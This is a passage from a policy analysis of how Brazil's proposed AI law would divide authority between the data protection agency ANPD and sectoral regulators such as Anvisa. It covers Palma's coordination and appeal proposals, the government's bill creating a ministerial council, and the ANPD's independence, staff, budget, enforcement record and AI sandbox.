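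Palma replies that "residual regulator" is not an established term in Brazilian public law. She would keep the function but drop the name to avoid confusion. She traces the basis of article 47 to an April 2024 proposal by FGV's Núcleo Público, a public law group. That version would have excluded activities with a self-regulatory body, and Palma suggests a similar exception for bodies that the ANPD authorises and supervises. She supports the residual role in principle but doubts that the ANPD could carry it out across the whole economy.

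### Tools for preventing and settling disputes

Most of Palma's tools are meant to find conflicts before a rule takes effect. The ANPD would run a website, the unified agenda, listing every AI rule that a member of the SIA was preparing. Other members could comment when a regulator began work on a rule and again when it published a new draft after public consultation, but the regulator would not have to follow their comments. Members could also reuse one another's impact analyses, consultation results and legal opinions. She cites an FGV survey that found federal agencies had issued 50.1% of their rules without an impact analysis, so a public record of how each rule came about would be useful in itself.

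If two regulators found that they were working on the same subject, they could write a single rule together, perhaps with a general part from the ANPD and a special part from Anvisa. They could also stop their separate projects and commit to starting a joint one. In her explanation, Palma gives them one year to restart after shelving work already under way, but in her draft article she gives them two. The difference matters because a sector could be without the rule in the meantime.

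The third tool, the coordinated decision, has existed in federal law since 2021. It currently requires at least three public bodies and excludes cases about penalties, and Palma knows of no time the government has used it. Her simpler version is a structured meeting between two or more regulators and Cria. They present their positions, debate them and record what they agree on. Any resulting rule must include the points of agreement, but the procedure does not settle the points still in dispute.

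For disputes between regulators, Palma adopts two further proposals from FGV's Núcleo Público. A regulator could appeal against a rule that encroached on its area of authority, and the appeal would suspend the rule. Sectoral regulators could challenge an ANPD rule for not being general, for harming their sector or for creating excessive bureaucracy. The ANPD could challenge a sectoral rule that contradicted a general rule or broke an agreement between them. The body that issued the rule would decide the appeal. If it rejected the appeal, the regulator that had appealed could take the dispute to one of the conciliation chambers of the Attorney General's Office (AGU), which represents and advises the federal government.

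Suspension gives each side a reason to consult the other first, but it could also delay useful rules. Almost any costly duty might count as harming a sector, so one regulator could hold up a general rule that protects people in many other sectors. In her explanation, Palma recommends these appeals and the AGU's involvement, but she leaves them out of the articles she wrote for Congress. A law based only on those articles would include the tools for discussion but no way to resolve a deadlock.

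In response to Bioni's third question, Palma drafted a new chapter for the law on regulatory agencies. The chapter would make the agencies part of the SIA, commit them to cooperating with the coordinator and confirm that they write and monitor the AI rules for their sectors. She regards it as helpful but largely symbolic. The law covers only some of the sectoral regulators.

Although the question was about reinforcing the ANPD's role, the chapter mostly confirms the role of the agencies and calls each of them the "sectoral interpretive authority". If Congress adopted this chapter along with Data Privacy Brasil's clause on interpretation, Anvisa and the ANPD could each claim the right to interpret the rules on medical software.

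### The same dispute under both proposals

The difference is clearest in the earlier example of the program that sets the order in which doctors look at medical scans. Anvisa puts it on the high-risk list, but the ANPD thinks it only sorts files. Under Data Privacy Brasil's amendments, the ANPD would probably prevail within the administration.

Under Palma's proposals, Anvisa would announce its draft list on the unified agenda, and the ANPD could object. The two might hold a coordinated decision and agree, for instance, that programs that only rename files are not high-risk. If they still disagreed about the scan program, Anvisa could publish its list anyway. In Palma's view, only the sectoral regulators have the power to draw up these lists, so the ANPD could not revise Anvisa's directly.

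The ANPD could appeal if it had already issued a general rule that the list contradicted, such as one on how to assess effects on fundamental rights. This would suspend the list while Anvisa considered the appeal, and the case could then go to the AGU. While the list was suspended, patients might lack the protection that the high-risk duties were meant to provide.

But the ANPD could instead use article 12, which lets it reclassify individual systems but requires it to collaborate with the sectoral regulators. Palma defines this collaboration as non-binding, so the ANPD could remove the scan program from the high-risk category over Anvisa's objection. Anvisa could not use Palma's appeal procedure, which applies to rules, not to decisions about a single product. It would have to argue that its reserved power over the lists prevents the ANPD from using article 12 this way.

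The same route would help patients if Anvisa had left the program off its list. The ANPD could reclassify the program as high-risk without having to show that a power to revise classifications covers omissions, which it might have to do under Data Privacy Brasil's wording. Palma's coordinator would therefore have less control over sectoral rules than Data Privacy Brasil's, but perhaps nearly as much over an individual product.

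## Whether the ANPD has the independence and capacity to supervise AI

Even with strong legal powers, the ANPD could be a weak coordinator if the government controlled its decisions or it had too few people to carry them out. Its independence depends on who appoints its directors, sets its budget and can overrule it, while its capacity depends on staff, money and technical skill. The ANPD has gained legal autonomy and many new employees since 2025. But its budget remains small, it has taken on large new duties outside AI, and a government bill would place a council made up mostly of ministers above it.

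### From the Presidency to a regulatory agency

The data protection law, the LGPD, dates from August 2018, and a law of July 2019 created the ANPD as an office within the Presidency of the Republic. Its first directors were not appointed until November 2020. In October 2022 the ANPD became an *autarquia*, with its own legal personality, according to its president's chronology (Ortunho Junior (2025), in *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*). Bioni had supported that change while serving on the ANPD's advisory council, the CNPD.

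On 17 September 2025 the government turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency through Provisional Measure 1,317. A provisional measure takes effect immediately as law but lapses unless Congress approves it in time. The Chamber approved this one on 9 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Provisional Measure No. 1.317 entered into force*. On 25 February the president signed the resulting statute, Law 15,352, which made the change permanent.

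The new law, Congresso Nacional's *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026), gives the ANPD functional, technical, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy. The LGPD previously mentioned only technical and decision-making autonomy. The ANPD remains linked to the Ministry of Justice, but it now comes under the general law on regulatory agencies, as Anatel and Anvisa do.

The LGPD already gave the directors some protection. The president of the Republic chooses them and the Senate confirms them. They serve fixed terms and lose office only if they resign, a final criminal or civil judgment requires it, or they are dismissed after disciplinary proceedings. Law 15,352 lets the current directors finish their terms and applies the rules for agencies to later appointments. Those rules stagger the terms, which makes it harder for a new president to replace the whole board at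 once.

The government still has considerable influence over the ANPD. The president sets its internal structure and senior posts by decree, most recently in Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026). The executive also drafts the federal budget, which Congress votes on. Financial autonomy helps the ANPD manage the money it receives but does not guarantee enough funding.

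### Bioni on independence and resources

Bioni has written more about the ANPD's independence than about its resources. In 2023 he called for it to have technical, administrative and financial independence, which correspond to three of the five kinds of autonomy in the new law.

His 2024 programme for a second term on the CNPD, which Data Privacy Brasil published, is mainly about the council. He wanted a simple majority of members, not only the president, to be able to call a meeting. He also wanted the council to consult the public twice on the national data protection policy, first on its themes and then on the draft. He hoped the ANPD's work would connect more closely to people's real problems with their data.

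A council that met regularly and in public could give the ANPD useful advice and make its failings more visible. But the CNPD only advises, so it could not protect the ANPD from a minister or increase its budget. The programme makes no proposals about the ANPD's money or staff. Bioni's colleague Paula Guedes had been more direct in 2023, when she made ending the ANPD's shortages a condition for accepting it as the AI authority.

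In questions they put to Palma in 2025, Bioni and Data Privacy Brasil cited the ANPD's conversion into an agency and its new powers as reasons to consider strengthening its coordinating role in the law on agencies.

### The government's bill and the council of ministers

On 8 December 2025 the government sent Congress a separate bill on the SIA with Presidential Message 1,845. Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* records that the bill was introduced in the Chamber that day as PL 6237/2025.

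The reason was partly constitutional. Only the president may propose certain laws that create federal executive bodies or give them new duties, but PL 2338 began in the Senate, so a court could strike down its provisions on the SIA. CGI.br (2026), the committee that sets guidelines for the internet in Brazil, says the government sent its own bill to avoid this defect. In their explanatory statement, the ministers say more generally that the executive should propose how to organise itself for the work that AI regulation would require.

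The bill has not become law. In August 2026, the law firm TozziniFreire described it as a complement to PL 2338 that had complicated the legislative situation (*Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, 2026).

The proposal, reproduced in Marques Junior (2025), would create a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) as the highest body for national AI policy. The heads of up to five ministries would sit on it with the head of the ANPD. The Senate text places no such council above the ANPD.

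Under the government's bill, the ANPD would still issue binding general rules and act as the residual regulator. But it would have less power over individual products, because that bill would let sectoral regulators audit and reclassify systems, and the ANPD could do so only where no sectoral regulator exists. If this version prevailed, the ANPD could not use article 12 of the Senate text to overrule Anvisa on the program that orders medical scans.

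### Whether the council would weaken the ANPD's independence

The main concern is that the president can dismiss ministers at any time, and ministers would outnumber the ANPD five to one on a full council. The council would approve strategic guidelines for AI regulation, which the ANPD and the sectoral regulators would implement. It would also promote economic development through AI, so wanting to attract investment could affect how strict it thinks the rules should be.

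There is also a possible conflict of interest. The ANPD would monitor whether high-risk AI systems in the federal administration met minimum transparency standards, so it would be checking ministries whose heads helped to set its guidelines.

In the bill's defence, the council could not cancel an ANPD rule, decide a case against a company or remove a director. It could require the ANPD to consider updating the list of high-risk uses, but could not dictate the result. The council would have to consult the members of the SIA before approving guidelines, but would not have to follow their advice. An elected government also has good reason to set a national policy on AI, and a common policy might prevent some disputes between regulators.

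How much independence the ANPD would lose depends largely on how binding the guidelines are. Article 8 of the government's bill requires regulators only to take the council's guidance into account when they make rules, inspect companies and impose penalties, but Article 9 requires them to comply with the guidelines when they decide which duties to relax or waive.

Suppose the council adopted a guideline that small developers of hiring software should be exempt from impact assessments. If hiring had no sectoral regulator, the ANPD would decide whether to grant the exemption, but it would find it hard to refuse. It could cite its decision-making autonomy under Law 15,352, but the government could reply that the AI law was later and more specific. The council would therefore have most influence over exemptions, where companies have much to gain from lobbying ministers.

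The ANPD supports the bill. Baumert (2025), in *ANPD supports Brazilian government's AI bill, outlines governance plans*, reported on 9 December that Iagê Miola, one of the agency's directors, had spoken in favour of it. That month, Ortunho Junior presented the agency as preparing to become the central regulator in the SIA. This support suggests that the ANPD's leaders could accept the arrangement. But their support is limited evidence that the agency would remain independent, because the bill would give these leaders a role that the ANPD had sought since 2023, and they depend on the government for posts and money.

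CGI.br welcomed the collaborative design of both bills and asked for a seat on Cria, which the government's version would turn into an advisory committee of civil society and business. In its note, CGI.br compares the ANPD's place in the two bills but does not discuss whether the council would weaken the agency.

Bioni's 2023 statement and 2024 programme predate the government's bill and do not establish what he thinks of the CBIA. A council of ministers with power over exemptions fits poorly with the independence he wanted for the ANPD. But he has supported sharing responsibility for AI among many public bodies, and he might accept a council that set only broad policy.

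### Staff and money

The ANPD's staff has grown much faster than its budget. The figures up to 2025 and the 2026 budget come from Ortunho Junior, and the 2026 staff figure comes from Lobato (2026), *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*.

| Year | Staff | Budget (R$ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 50 | – |
| 2022 | 77 | 38.1 |
| 2023 | 121 | 36.8 |
| 2024 | 141 | 23.9 |
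| 2025 | 157 | 14.0 |
| 2026 | about 500 | 15.6 |

The 2025 staff figure excludes contractors and interns, who brought the total workforce to 218 that September. The ANPD also ran a selection process in 2025 for up to 213 temporary employees, so temporary recruits probably account for much of the later growth. They can help with urgent work, but the agency may lose their experience when their contracts end.

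Law 15,352 should make the workforce more stable by creating 200 permanent posts for specialists in data protection regulation, which the ANPD fills through public examinations. The specialists earn the same as their counterparts at Anatel and Anvisa, from about R$17,700 to R$29,100 a month since April 2026. They can seize goods, close premises and call on the police if someone obstructs an inspection.

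The government created these posts, along with 18 senior ones, by converting 797 vacant clerical positions elsewhere in the administration. It expected this exchange to save money, according to the Senado Federal's *Sumário Executivo de Medida Provisória*. A further 26 senior posts would cost about R$5.1 million a year. Hiring still depends on money in the annual budget. Until the end of 2028, the ANPD can also requisition staff from other federal bodies, which cannot refuse. This gives it experienced people quickly, but it will have to replace any who return to their old employers.

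The budget figures for 2025 and 2026 cover discretionary spending, such as computing, premises and outsourced services. Ortunho Junior estimated that the ANPD would need R$24.7 million for these costs in 2026 without expanding and R$39 million with its planned expansion. The R$15.6 million in the 2026 figures would cover about 40% of the larger sum. The ANPD will gain less capacity from additional employees if it cannot pay for the equipment and services they need.

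### The enforcement record

Between 2021 and December 2025, the ANPD completed 27 inspection proceedings and had 55 more under way. It had imposed six sanctions and was considering five others. Over the same period it received 1,471 reports of data security incidents, according to Ortunho Junior.

The ANPD has imposed few sanctions, partly because of a deliberate policy. It first monitors companies and asks them to correct problems, and it punishes those that refuse or repeatedly break the rules. Its cases have included WhatsApp's privacy policy, TikTok's treatment of children and facial recognition in football stadiums. A company in such a case may change its conduct without being fined.

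But the policy does not show that the ANPD could supervise many more companies. Palma explains that Brazilian regulators have adopted this cooperative approach because they lack the staff and money for adequate inspections. She also argues that companies in Brazil are unlikely to be caught and that the government collects very little of the money owed in fines. The threat of punishment under the AI law would have little effect if companies did not expect to be inspected.

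The ANPD has also been slow to make rules. Rules on data protection impact reports were on its agenda for 2023 and 2024, but its draft *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028* schedules their approval for the second half of 2027. These reports resemble the algorithmic impact assessments in the AI bill, for which the ANPD would also write general rules. A similar delay would be more serious under Data Privacy Brasil's amendments, because sectoral regulators would have to wait for the ANPD's rules before adding their own.

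### The law protecting children online

The ANPD's new staff have other work besides AI. The government put the ANPD in charge of enforcing Law 15,211 of September 2025, known as the ECA Digital, which protects children and adolescents online and took effect on 17 March 2026. This work includes overseeing age checks, parental controls, product design and advertising to children. The ANPD also accredits organisations that can ask platforms to remove content that violates children's rights.

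Two decrees of May 2026 gave the ANPD additional work on internet platforms generally. They require providers to take care to prevent certain serious harms, and the ANPD must specify which services the duty covers and how it will check compliance. Nine of the 17 topics in the ANPD's draft agenda concern children or online safety.

Some of this work would help the ANPD supervise AI. The agenda includes rules on children's use of chatbots and on tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. But these tasks compete with rules of wider importance. The LGPD already gives people a right to have automated decisions reviewed, which resembles the right to human review in the AI bill. The ANPD does not plan to publish its impact analysis on these reviews until the first half of 2028, and the two-year agenda includes no date for final approval.

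### The AI centre and the sandbox

The ANPD is also building technical skill. In September 2026 it said it was setting up an AI centre within its department for technological innovation. According to Lobato, Lucas Anjos, who runs the department, said the centre would develop computing infrastructure and specialist staff. The department had grown from 17 people in April to 43. The ANPD is already investigating the use of personal data to train generative AI, so it needs these skills whether or not Congress passes the AI bill.

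The AI sandbox gives its staff practical experience. In a regulatory sandbox, companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The ANPD's first one examines how to make automated decisions easier to observe and explain, with support from the University of São Paulo and the United Nations Development Programme. It includes three companies:

- Metatext, which makes a security platform for autonomous AI agents;
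- Synapse AI, which is developing a system for managing railways in real time;
- Prevvine, which makes a medical AI tool based on language models.

Testing began on 18 March 2026. The first monitoring report, published on 2 July, found that the companies and the university's AI centre needed to communicate better. It also described methods for protecting data, such as Metatext's use of artificial data in place of real records, according to TozziniFreire. The ANPD expected to publish the full results by the end of October and planned a second sandbox for 2027 on the technology needed to protect children online.

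The ANPD can learn from the sandbox what evidence to request from a developer and which explanations are technically possible. The sandbox is a poor test of enforcement, because the companies applied to take part and have reason to cooperate. Two of the products are also for railways and medicine, which have their own regulators, so they give the ANPD less direct experience of the sectors where it would have to supervise AI alone.

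### Palma's warning about residual powers

Palma's main warning about capacity concerns those sectors. As residual regulator, the ANPD would be responsible for every economic activity in Brazil without a regulator, and the task would grow as new industries appeared. She fears that an activity could be "formally regulated" while nobody had the capacity to regulate it in practice. The government's bill would extend the role to social activities as well.

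Palma believes the AI law would disrupt the ANPD much more than it would the sectoral regulators. Data Privacy Brasil's amendments would add to the ANPD's burden, since it would also review other regulators' lists of high-risk AI and pay for the expert committee, Cecia.

The ANPD's budget is small beside that of a large sectoral regulator such as Anatel. The government's budget proposal for 2026 allocated R$205.1 million in discretionary operating funds to Anatel and R$15.5 million to the ANPD, about one thirteenth as much. In Ortunho Junior's comparison of 12 federal agencies, the ANPD had the smallest budget, and the water agency, which had the next smallest, had almost twice as much. The 2026 proposal did increase the ANPD's allocation by 11% while cutting Anatel's by 27%.

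The comparison exaggerates the difference in capacity for AI, because Anatel also pays for work such as monitoring the radio spectrum. But Anatel regulates one sector, while the ANPD would set general rules for all sectors and supervise those that nobody else covers. According to TozziniFreire, Anatel has already put eight AI principles, including non-discrimination and explainability, into binding rules for telecommunications companies.

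Palma wants the ANPD to reduce its residual workload by helping to create regulators where none exist. It could train public bodies that could become regulators, or encourage groups of municipalities to set up joint agencies. Her example is a consortium in the Paraíba Valley that handles environmental licensing for its member towns. She also suggests temporary centres that combine staff from several public bodies. A whistleblower programme could also help the ANPD learn of dangerous uses of AI that its inspectors would be unlikely to find.

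The whistleblower programme could start soonest, because existing law allows it. New regulators would take longer and would need money and trained staff of their own. Until they were ready, the ANPD would remain responsible for their sectors. In hiring, for example, it would have to examine impact assessments, investigate complaints from rejected applicants and inspect software used by employers across the country. This is more realistic now that the ANPD has more staff than when Palma wrote her opinion in November 2025, but it must also enforce the LGPD and the law protecting children online.
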